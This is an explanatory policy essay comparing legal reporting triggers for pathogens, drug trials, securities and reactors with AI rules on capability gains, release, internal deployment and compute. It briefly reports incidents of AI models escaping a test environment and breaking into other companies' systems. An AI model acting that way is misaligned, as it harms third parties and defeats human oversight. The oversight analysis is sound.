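# What triggers a report: pathogens, drug trials, reactors and securities compared with AI capability gains

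## What a reporting trigger is and how to judge one

A reporting trigger is the event or condition that creates a legal duty to tell an authority something. Laws on dangerous or high-stakes work set this trigger at very different points. In the United States, a laboratory must register before it possesses certain pathogens and toxins, a drug company must file an application before it first gives a new drug to people, and a utility needs a permit before it builds a reactor. A company must file papers before it offers securities to the public, and a listed company must file again soon after certain important events.

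A gain in an AI model's ability is harder to detect and date. Suppose a company trains a model that is much better than its predecessor at breaking into computer networks. Officials would like to know while the model is still inside the lab. But no leak or explosion marks the gain, and the company may learn of it weeks later, or never. Lawmakers therefore have to choose a proxy for the gain (an amount of computing, a test result, the first use by staff, or an accident) and require the company to report that.

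Pressure for such a duty grew during 2026. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a survey of AI rules by the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the second Trump administration first considered government review of models before deployment after the AI company Anthropic gave its Mythos model a restricted release in April. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. In July, after a model had got out of its developer's test environment, Representative Erin Houchin said that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can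 do". The groups were arguing for binding rules and put the case strongly, though they also credited companies with progress on voluntary agreements. Houchin was concerned about an escape, which happens on a particular day and can be written up, while the groups were concerned about what models can do, which is a standing condition that nobody knows until somebody measures it.

### The parts of a trigger

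Many US states require drivers to report certain car crashes. In a simplified version of the rule, a driver who knows, or reasonably should know, of a collision that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage must report it to the state motor vehicle department within ten days. The collision is the event. Injury or more than $1,000 of damage is the threshold, which excludes most minor scrapes. "Knows, or reasonably should know" is the knowledge standard, meaning what the reporter must know or believe before the ten days begin. The ten days are the clock, and the department is the recipient. The last part is the consequence, which is slight here because the department only records the crash and the driver can keep driving.

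The parts of a trigger interact. Suppose the driver sees a cracked bumper and guesses at $400 in repairs, but eight days later a garage calls to say that a broken sensor behind it brings the bill to $1,800. If the rule required actual knowledge, the ten days to report would start with the garage's call. Under "reasonably should know", the department could argue that they started when the driver saw the bumper, leaving two. A lab is in much the same position when a worrying test result comes in after its staff have used the model for a month.

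A threshold can apply to the thing being regulated or to the person or company responsible for it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by a nonprofit that studies technology policy, describes both kinds. California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model as one built with more than 10^26 computing operations, and use revenue only to identify the "large" developers among those that build one. A draft federal bill of June 2026 would have required a company to have at least $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer. Sponsors of a later version took a different approach, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte published praise for "tying coverage to substantial AI research and development investments".

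A reporting deadline can be counted forward from an event, as in the crash rule, or backward from a planned act, as in a rule that requires a report thirty days beforehand. Counting backward works only when the reporter controls when the act happens, so it can't be used for discoveries.

Who receives a report matters more for AI than for cars, because a public report of a new hacking ability could help attackers. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with this by providing for a classified process to measure models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

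### Notice and permission

Notice only informs the authority, as the driver does in the crash example. If the law requires permission, the work may not go ahead until the authority allows it or a waiting period ends without an objection. A haulage firm, for example, needs a permit before it moves an oversize load.

A badly drawn trigger that catches harmless work wastes somebody's afternoon on paperwork if it requires only notice, but may leave engineers and expensive machines idle if it requires permission. Permission also has to come before the act, whereas notice may come before or after. The argument against requiring only notice is that officials who learn of a danger but have no power to act on it are little better off than before. Defenders of notice can answer that governments know too little about AI models to license them sensibly, and that they would learn from the reports.

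American policy has not settled whether frontier models should need government permission. Section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 bars reading its framework for frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. According to CSIS, ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, now before Congress, as a full licensing regime for advanced models that would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. A government can evidently restrict access to a model without a permission rule, but developers then have no fixed event to plan around.

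### The stages of a model's life

Large AI models go through roughly the same stages. In pretraining, software has the model predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. Engineers can forecast a run's average error from its size much better than which skills the finished model will have.

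Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks that a program or another model can score, such as writing code that must pass tests, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Evaluation means testing, and dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Scores depend heavily on the testers' effort. A model may fail a hacking exercise on a single attempt without help but pass it when testers supply better tools, clearer instructions and a hundred tries. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than a high score is that it has one.

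Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model for real work, such as writing the company's software or running its experiments. Release makes the model available to outsiders, whether to everyone, to a few chosen partners, or as files anyone can download. Later upgrades include further training, new tools and more computing time for each task.

In practice the stages overlap. Engineers test saved copies while training continues, and staff may already be working with one copy while reinforcement learning goes on with another. An engineer who tries a new model on the company's real code is testing it and using it at once, which is awkward for a law that treats the two differently. A gain in ability can come to light at any stage:

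| Stage | How a gain can appear | What the lab has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Broad improvement as the weights change | Prediction error; quick tests of saved copies |
| Reinforcement learning | Sharp improvement in the skills under training, sometimes in others | Scores on training tasks |
| Evaluation | The weights stay the same, but testers find an ability that was already there | Test results |
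| Internal deployment | Tools, long tasks and many copies working together extend what the model can do | Staff experience, activity logs, accidents |
| Release | Outsiders find uses that the lab missed | User reports, evidence of misuse |
| Later upgrades | New training, tools or computing time lift an existing model | Comparison with the earlier version |

### The AI rules and where they stand

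In early December 2026 the position was as follows.

- EU AI Act: the European Union enacted it in June 2024 and it is in force. Developers may sign its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models as one way to show that they comply.
- California SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act: Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and Center Forward (2026) gives January 1, 2026 as the day it took effect.
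- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act: Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025.
- Illinois SB 315: the state enacted it in mid-2026, according to the consultancy KPMG (2026).
- Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI: President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on the first day of the new administration, as an article on the legal site Mondaq recalls.
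- Executive Order 14409: President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. It directs federal agencies to design a framework that AI developers may join or ignore.
- FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925: its sponsors introduced it on July 23, 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows its referral to House committees. Representative Lori Trahan has since put forward a revised version. It is not law.
- MONITOR Act: Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3, 2026, in a release that Targeted News Service carried. It is not law.
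- SAFE AI Act, short for Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence: three House members published an outline on November 19, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. It is not law.

CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in American bills to the revoked 2023 order. The state laws look less likely to be overridden than they did in the summer. The draft federal bill of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, but Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three current proposals would displace stronger state rules.

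### Six tests

The first test of a trigger is whether drafters can define the event in advance. A collision is easy to define, but "a large gain in ability" is not, since two honest engineers could disagree about whether one had occurred. Executive Order 14409 gets around this difficulty by letting officials set the threshold and change it as models improve, and by letting developers ask the government whether a model still under development meets it. This keeps the definition current, but a lab cannot tell from a published text whether its model meets the threshold.

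A clearly defined trigger is of little use if the company cannot tell when it has been met. Companies can count training operations and log the day staff first got access to a model. But they know about a dangerous ability only if they have looked for it, so a reporting duty that starts with knowledge gives them a reason not to look. A drafter who picks a trigger based on knowledge probably needs to add a separate duty to test.

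A trigger should also be judged by when the report arrives. A crash report arrives after the damage, which is acceptable because the department mostly wants a record. Officials who want to prepare for a new hacking ability need lead time. Executive Order 14409 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that need better cyber defenses, and such organizations take time to patch their systems. The order's voluntary framework would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer passes it to other trusted partners. A report due only at release would come later still, and would never cover a model that the company keeps for itself.

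A trigger can be judged partly by how hard it is to avoid. Two drivers can stay under a damage threshold by settling in cash and calling the damage $900. A lab could stop a training run just short of a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which duties apply, or keep describing everyday staff use as testing. A trigger can also miss cases that nobody meant to hide. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, argued that its threshold could miss smaller models that reached worrying abilities through more efficient training. EU regulators can partly fix this by designating a smaller model directly, but developers then cannot be sure in advance whether the rules cover their models.

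The same critics also had the opposite complaint, that the threshold might catch routine work nowhere near the frontier. A good trigger yields few useless reports, because an agency with a small staff can read twenty filings closely but can barely look at two thousand. A fixed threshold tends to produce more filings every year. For example, $1,000 in car damage once meant a serious dent, and now a cracked sensor is enough. Revenue and spending tests reduce the number of companies that must report, but they don't stop a large company from filing on every minor update.

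Finally, an outsider should be able to check whether a trigger has been met. After a car crash, there are two cars, a second driver and usually an insurer to consult. A large training run can be checked against chip purchases and electricity bills. But when a lab judges that its model falls below some level of danger, outsiders have only the lab's own papers to go on unless somebody else can test the model. Legislators have found such testing hard to secure. CSIS recounts that lawmakers in New York and California each put compulsory third-party evaluation in a draft and then removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. Companies have gone part of the way by agreement. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that AI labs have agreed to engage outside safety auditors by December 31.

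These tests conflict. The start of a big training run is easy to define, early and fairly visible from outside, but it reveals little about what the model will be able to do. The result of a capability test is a much better guide to ability, but it depends on how hard the lab tried to elicit that ability. How much each test should count depends on what the authority means to do with the report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises policymakers to state the outcome they want before choosing one. It also calls for a way to replace the measure, as well as adjust the number, when the measure stops tracking that outcome. A crude measure of the computing used in training is enough for an agency that only wants to know how many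 powerful models exist, but an agency that has to warn hospitals needs to learn about a model's hacking ability weeks ahead.

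## Reporting at sale or release

A reporting duty that starts at sale makes sense when a product harms people mainly after they buy it. This is true of company shares but only partly true of new medicines, because volunteers take them in trials first. Most AI duties now in force start when a developer releases a model, and much of the dispute over them is about whether a frontier model can also harm people before release, as a medicine can in trials.

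### Stock offerings and new drugs

Under Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company generally may not offer shares to the American public until it has filed a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and may not sell any until the statement takes effect. The statement describes the business, its finances, its managers and its risks. By law it takes effect 20 days after filing, but companies usually delay that date while SEC staff send questions. The staff check that the disclosure is complete but do not judge whether the shares are a good buy, so a company may sell stock in a venture that is likely to fail if it describes the venture honestly.

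Before the filing, the SEC may know almost nothing about the company. The Act exempts sales that involve no public offering, and a firm can grow for a decade on venture funding, sending the SEC only a short notice after each round. The Supreme Court limited that exemption in *SEC v. Ralston Purina* (1953). Ralston Purina, an animal feed company, had sold stock to its own employees, including a bakeshop foreman and an electrician, and argued that an offer inside the company was private. The Court ruled against it because the employees lacked the information that registration would have given them and so could not protect themselves.

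A company may not market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an application with evidence that the drug is safe and effective. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected. Congress began requiring explicit approval in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in many countries. Thalidomide did not go on sale in the United States in the early 1960s because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking the manufacturer for better data. But the manufacturer had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over a thousand doctors, which the law treated as testing. About 20,000 patients took them, including pregnant women, some of whom had babies with the defects.

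Today a separate rule covers a drug's first use in people, so the FDA usually has years of trial plans, safety reports and results before a company applies to sell the drug. AI rules triggered by release give officials less advance information, closer to what the SEC gets. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) contrasts drug trials with AI law, which requires little disclosure until a model reaches outside users.

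According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, floated a licensing approach for AI modeled on FDA drug approval. The legal site Just Security calls the comparison imperfect, since a drug is a discrete compound with a known formula that scientists can test. A manufacturer can show that next year's pill matches the one in the trial, but an AI developer can train a model further or connect it to new tools within days, so that the version in use is no longer the one approved.

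### Duties that begin when a model leaves the lab

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with," deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). To deploy means to make the model available to a third party. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. Nobody reviews the report first, and the developer can post it on launch day.

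The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised, has much the same trigger. The text on Representative Lori Trahan's website defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving someone a model mainly for development or evaluation does not count. Without that exception, a developer would incur a duty by sending its model to an outside tester, which would discourage testing. The exception leaves some room for abuse, since a company might call a pilot with two hundred corporate customers an evaluation because it produces feedback.

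The bill defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Read literally, this excludes a jump in ability from further training if customers get the model the same way as before. The developer might have to report the retrained version as a "new" model, but the bill does not define "new". A Commerce Department official would write the criteria within 180 days of enactment. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could send its report to that official and publish it later, which would suit a restricted release.

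In the European Union the trigger is "placing on the market". Developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice send the regulator a Model Report, with detailed evaluation results, for each general-purpose model with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. Kwon and Casper note that the developer must also update the report when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through access to more tools or more computing power for each task. That makes the EU duty the most informative of the release-based ones, though the first full report still comes only when the model enters the market.

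### Federal reviews before release

Executive Order 14409 adds a review of up to 30 days before a developer gives a model to trusted partners. The review is voluntary on paper, since the Federal Register text says only that developers "would be able to" take part, and developers can help choose the partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House canceled the signing of that draft in May, about three hours before the ceremony, after former White House AI adviser David Sacks phoned the president. The paper also notes that the Commerce Department had already signed agreements to test frontier labs' models before deployment, so the order mostly extended an existing practice.

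Officials finished the detailed framework in August and were still keeping it secret in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders know about its contents from people briefed at the White House. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without defining either phrase. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release, which rules out an early look at a model still in training.

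Employee access to the model would be limited during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If Nolan is right, a company could use a new model freely for months and then have to restrict its engineers' access for the 30 days before launch, even though the model is no more dangerous than it was the week before.

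In the summer of 2026, the practice was less voluntary than the text. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the events. The export controls of June 12 forced Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and Fable from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had requested this. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

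The Center for American Progress is a firm critic of the president, but OpenAI's own statement confirms that officials asked for a delay and got one. The center concedes that the June controls may have had good security grounds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also describes a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan's report. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

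No law requires a large American lab to submit a closed model, but refusing carries a risk that lawyers can't measure, because the criteria are secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Some companies that publish open weights told Nolan that they were unsure whether they could submit a model at all, and they fear that customers will prefer models with government approval. The MONITOR Act's licensing regime would at least put the requirement in a statute.

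### Three gaps and six weeks of Mythos

All of these duties apply only when a model goes to someone outside the lab. To examine what happens when it does not, Kwon and Casper compared the EU rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill, and found three gaps. They studied legal texts as of January 2026, so their findings show what a lab could lawfully leave out rather than what labs have left out.

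One test case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 after its staff had used it for at least six weeks. SB 53 was already in force by then. The announcement of the model's restricted release "set off alarm bells across Silicon Valley and Washington", according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Kwon and Casper first find that the scope of the rules is unclear. SB 53 ties the transparency report to third-party access, so Anthropic did not have to produce one while only its staff had Mythos. The law does require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". Six weeks of daily work by a whole engineering department would surely qualify, but six weeks of trials by thirty researchers might not. The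 company is the first to judge whether its use is extensive.

European law may reach further. The AI Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, and under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most models in working use inside a company would be covered. But they also say that regulators would receive only a general safety framework for internal models, since the detailed Model Report is required only for models placed on the market. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because a model that counts as placed on the market should presumably come with a report. The recital also exempts purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product to others and do not affect people's rights. Whether writing code for the next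 commercial model is "essential" to a product remains untested.

The paper also objects that compliance happens at fixed moments while internal models keep changing. It describes a hypothetical system that a company assesses in January and adjusts daily through February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was big enough to need reporting. An April report on Mythos could have accurately described the April version and still left out the versions that staff were using in March. The EU's update rule helps, but the developer decides whether a change is material.

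The last gap is that regulators cannot learn about a model in internal use from outsiders. After a release, customers, researchers, journalists and rivals all examine the model, and officials can learn from them. The 2025 federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had something worth demanding. No release-based duty would have required Anthropic to tell them about Mythos before April, and anything it told them earlier was voluntary. Under SB 53, developers send the state summaries of internal-use risk only every three months, so six weeks of use can fall entirely between two of them.

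A federal review along the lines of Executive Order 14409 would have narrowed the gap but not closed it, because thirty days before the handover to partners, Anthropic's staff would already have had the model for at least twelve days. The six-week interval was fairly short, but it ended because Anthropic chose to end it, and none of these release-based duties would have stopped it from lasting a year.

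### The case for waiting until release

The best argument for accepting that interval draws on "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organizations. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that economic and social effects come mostly with adoption, whose pace depends on training, procurement, regulation and habit. Electricity took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it.

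They apply the same reasoning to misuse. A model that writes a convincing email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so the stronger defenses are downstream, in mail filters and browsers. Their later essay "AGI Is Not a Milestone" (2025) argues that no capability threshold will bring sudden effects on the world. If that is right, a law that requires a report at the moment of a capability gain targets an event of little consequence, and release is a sensible time to report because the model then starts to acquire users and uses that officials can assess.

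Narayanan and Kapoor were not writing about reporting triggers, and they favor transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems. But their account supports two practical arguments for requiring reports at release. First, researchers can work freely, since a team can train an unusual model, study it for a month and delete it without consulting a lawyer. Second, there are few reports to read. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a count by Neil Chilson, a policy analyst at the Abundance Institute, of six models released in one three-month period. A small office could read six reports carefully, but not one for every saved copy that every lab tested over those months, and most of those copies would never have affected anyone outside the labs.

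### Harm and speed inside the lab

The argument from slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and banks but much weaker for the AI lab itself, which can adopt a new model the day it works. Its staff built the model, need no sales contract, and would use it on their own software. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's code, and Altman's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. A model that helps to build its successor affects the public through that successor. If officials first hear of the model at release, its successor may already be well advanced.

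Internal versions can also be riskier than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request because developers have not trained them to refuse, and internal systems with permission to change code or start training runs. Harm can also occur before any customer is involved. An unreleased OpenAI model played a part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Nolan, Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security test, after a contractor's mistake gave it internet access. Thalidomide also caused harm in America through tablets given out nominally for testing.

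A defender of release triggers can fairly answer that these break-ins were accidents, and that a duty to report accidents would cover them without putting every internal model on a government list. That duty would not cover faster research, where nothing goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory justifies waiting until release when the danger comes from what customers will do with a model. When the developer is the main user, adoption has already happened by then, so their reasoning supports an earlier report.

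### Scoring the sale trigger

| Test | Public offering of shares | Marketing a new drug | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can drafters define the event? | Yes, with court rulings on what is "public" | Yes | Mostly; pilots and outside testing blur the edge |
| Can the company tell when it happens? | Yes | Yes | Yes for a new model, less surely for a modified one |
| Does the report come in time? | Yes, before anyone buys | Yes for buyers; an earlier rule protects trial volunteers | Barely for customers, too late for events inside the lab |
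| Is it hard to avoid? | No, a company can stay private | Yes, there is no lawful market without approval | No, a lab can keep the model and sell what it makes |
| Are useless reports few? | Fairly | Yes | Yes |
| Can an outsider check? | Yes | Yes | Yes for the release, no for earlier use |

Release does best as a trigger on definition, volume and checking, and worst on avoidance. A lab can avoid reporting without intending to. If a company earns more by using its strongest model in-house to design chips or write software than it would from subscribers, it can sell the chips and software without any third party ever using the model, and no release report is required. A company can also train a smaller model on the output of a large internal one and release only the smaller. The report would then describe the product accurately but might leave out the more capable model used to train it.

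Commercial pressure limits this today, because labs earn much of their income by selling access to their models and rivals push them to release good ones quickly. A private company that wants to raise large sums from the public has a similar reason to register with the SEC eventually. But a firm that stays private mainly endangers its own investors, who chose to invest. People whose computers an internal model might break into made no such choice and, like the Ralston Purina employees, lack access to the information they would need to protect themselves.

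## Reporting what is held: listed pathogens and registered AI developers

An AI lab that never releases its strongest model can avoid duties triggered by release. Regulators of dangerous microbes had the same problem in the 1990s. Their first rules applied when a laboratory sent or received a listed pathogen, so a laboratory that only stored one had nothing to report. Congress later required laboratories to report possession, and several AI laws and bills have tried a similar approach, attaching duties to model weights, computing clusters or the AI company itself.

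### From shipping germs to holding them

After a man obtained a dangerous microbe from a commercial laboratory by misrepresenting himself, the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 directed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the most dangerous biological agents and toxins and to control their movement between laboratories. *Additional Requirements for Facilities Transferring or Receiving Select Agents* (1996), the final HHS rule in the Federal Register, required facilities to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before sending or receiving a "select agent", the legal name for a listed pathogen or toxin. The requirement took effect on April 15, 1997.

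Two years later a House subcommittee examined the results. *The Threat of Bioterrorism in America* (House Committee on Commerce, 1999) is the record of that hearing. The subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, said the rule missed holders who had acquired their stocks before April 1997, cultured the organisms from natural sources, or got them through informal transfers. Only about 120 facilities had registered, against an official estimate of 200 to 300. Upton suspected widespread noncompliance and thought the rule encouraged it, because officials could hardly prove a violation without catching someone sending or receiving the organisms. Laboratories also did not have to report thefts. The full committee's chairman, Tom Bliley, added that a convicted felon could lawfully keep anthrax in a garage unless the FBI could prove an intent to use it as a weapon.

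Bart Stupak, a Democrat on the subcommittee, objected that most people who handle these organisms do so to fight infectious disease, which he said killed more than 100,000 Americans a year. He feared that laboratories would drop the work if the government demanded the security of a nuclear weapons site. He also doubted that CDC could police them, since it was a research agency that had never issued a regulation before the shipping rules.

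In the fall of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and infected 17 others. Officials worried that the anthrax had come from an American laboratory, and no agency had a complete list of the laboratories that held it. That October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which barred certain people, including felons and fugitives, from possessing select agents. In June 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act required every facility that possessed a select agent to register, whether or not it shipped one. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002), a letter from Congress's audit office to the health secretary, describes other changes, including a national database of holders and a review of the list of agents every two years. CDC's program staff thought their workload might grow tenfold.

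The government first had to find the holders. CDC and its counterpart at the Department of Agriculture, the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), planned to mail a notification form to about 190,000 facilities, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2002). According to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005), holders of agents that threaten crops and livestock had 60 days from the list's publication to notify the Department of Agriculture. GAO's *Overlap and Duplication* (2013) counted roughly 374 entities doing research with select agents between 2009 and 2011, about three times the number that had registered by 1999. Contacting so many facilities to find a few hundred holders was clumsy, but the transfer rule had given officials no better starting point.

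### How the select agent rules work

The rules for human pathogens are in *Select Agents and Toxins* (42 CFR Part 73). Companion rules cover pathogens of plants (7 CFR Part 331) and animals (9 CFR Part 121).

Reporting starts from a list of agents and toxins. HHS names 36, among them Ebola virus, ricin and the smallpox virus, and eight more that threaten both people and animals, such as the anthrax bacterium. The most dangerous, called "Tier 1," need extra security. The list also covers genetic material that can produce a listed virus, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. HHS may exclude a weakened strain, but the exclusion lapses if anyone restores the strain's virulence. When HHS added the SARS virus and two others on October 5, 2012, holders had 60 days to notify CDC. Holders who had never registered had about six months to comply with the rest of the rules.

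A laboratory must register before it possesses a select agent. Registration is a form of permission, not just notice, because HHS can inspect the laboratory first and can refuse. A certificate lasts up to three years and covers one location and the agents and activities it names. The laboratory must get approval before changing any of these. For example, a laboratory that has only stored the plague bacterium must apply before infecting mice with it. Under *18 USC 175b*, knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is a crime.

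The rules set no minimum quantity for living agents, because a few viable cells can grow into a large culture. Toxins do not reproduce, so the rules exempt small amounts, such as up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 milligrams of ricin. The limit applies to the total under one principal investigator, so two investigators in the same building could each hold 0.9 milligrams of botulinum neurotoxin without registering. Anyone who transfers an exempt amount must still record who received it and why they needed it.

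HHS or APHIS must also approve each person before they can have access to a select agent, after a security risk assessment by the Attorney General. Approval lasts at most three years. Access includes the ability to gain possession, so a technician with a key to the freezer needs approval even if they never open it.

The remaining duties depend on events, and each has its own clock:

| Event | What the laboratory must do | Clock |
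|---|---|---|
| A diagnostic laboratory identifies anthrax, Ebola, plague or another high-priority agent in a sample | Tell CDC or APHIS by phone, fax or email, then file a form | Immediately; form within 7 days |
| It identifies any other listed agent | File the form | 7 days |
| It still has the agent after identifying it | Transfer or destroy it | 7 days, or 30 for two groups of toxins |
| A laboratory wants to send an agent | Get authorization | Before shipping; authorization lasts 30 days |
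| A shipment arrives | File a receipt form | 2 business days |
| A shipment has not arrived 48 hours after the expected time | Notify CDC or APHIS | Immediately |
| A laboratory discovers a theft or loss | Notify CDC or APHIS and law enforcement, even if it recovers the material | Immediately; form within 7 days |
| It discovers a release that exposes staff or gets past the primary containment barriers | Notify CDC or APHIS | Immediately; form within 7 days |

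Of these rules, the exemption for diagnostic laboratories is closest to a duty to report a newly discovered AI ability. A hospital cannot know that a blood sample contains plague until it tests the sample, so it does not have to register in advance, and its reporting deadline runs from when it identifies the pathogen. This works because the hospital has a sick patient and would run the test anyway, whereas an AI developer has no comparable reason to check whether its model can help make a weapon.

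In its own assessment for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported that the registered laboratories it supervises were complying overall and that none of the year's few incidents posed a significant risk to public health or agriculture. In 2007 testimony, GAO warned that officials knew much less about the spread of high-containment laboratories outside the program. The program's list also omits many dangerous microbes. A laboratory can hold SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, without registering, although the list includes hybrids that combine it with virulence genes from the original SARS virus. Separate policies cover research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

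### Holding weights and holding computers

People could avoid the 1996 transfer rule by growing their own cultures. Frontier AI developers normally make their own models, so a reporting duty based on transfer would miss every frontier model until its developer transferred it. A duty based on possession would cover the model before then, but the drafter would have to decide what the developer possesses.

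President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that this category is similar to "frontier models" but not identical. These companies had to report who owned and possessed the models' weights and how they protected those weights from theft. Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

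A register of model weights would be the closest equivalent to a pathogen inventory. Someone who steals the weights can run the model, much as someone who steals a vial can grow the microbe, so officials have good reason to know who is guarding the weights. But weights are files that developers copy constantly. A single training run leaves a series of saved versions, and engineers then make compressed and fine-tuned variants and put them on servers in several places. A certificate that listed the weights held in one building, as pathogen certificates list agents, would be out of date within hours. A duty to report possession would also apply to every hobbyist who had downloaded an openly published model. Drafters could exempt published weights, much as the select agent rules exclude microbes in their natural environment, but the register would then not show who holds some very capable models.

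Clusters are easier to count. The 2023 order set an interim threshold of 10^20 operations per second in one data center with fast internal networking, roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips that were then standard. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations, the usual legal threshold for a frontier model, in less than twelve days, though real training runs are slower. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a defunct U.S. Senate bill, used the same capacity figure and would have required the owner to report only the facility's location and the owner's name.

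Outsiders can check a report about a computing cluster against the cluster's size and electricity use. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators could track which companies were scaling up pretraining by following computing power and energy, as long as scale was the main source of new ability. But cloud companies often own the clusters and rent them to others. An official who has only the owner's name and the cluster's address may not know which lab is using the machines, or whether the lab is training a new model or running an old one for customers.

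Both duties ended in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished it.

### Registering the company

An entity-based trigger applies to a company because of a characteristic of the company itself, usually how much it spends, and then covers its activities as a whole. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), which Dean Ball co-wrote before joining the White House science office, makes the main case for this kind of trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American law regulates drugs one product at a time but banks largely as institutions. They think AI developers are more like banks, because a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product dangerous, while a drug stays much the same after it ships.

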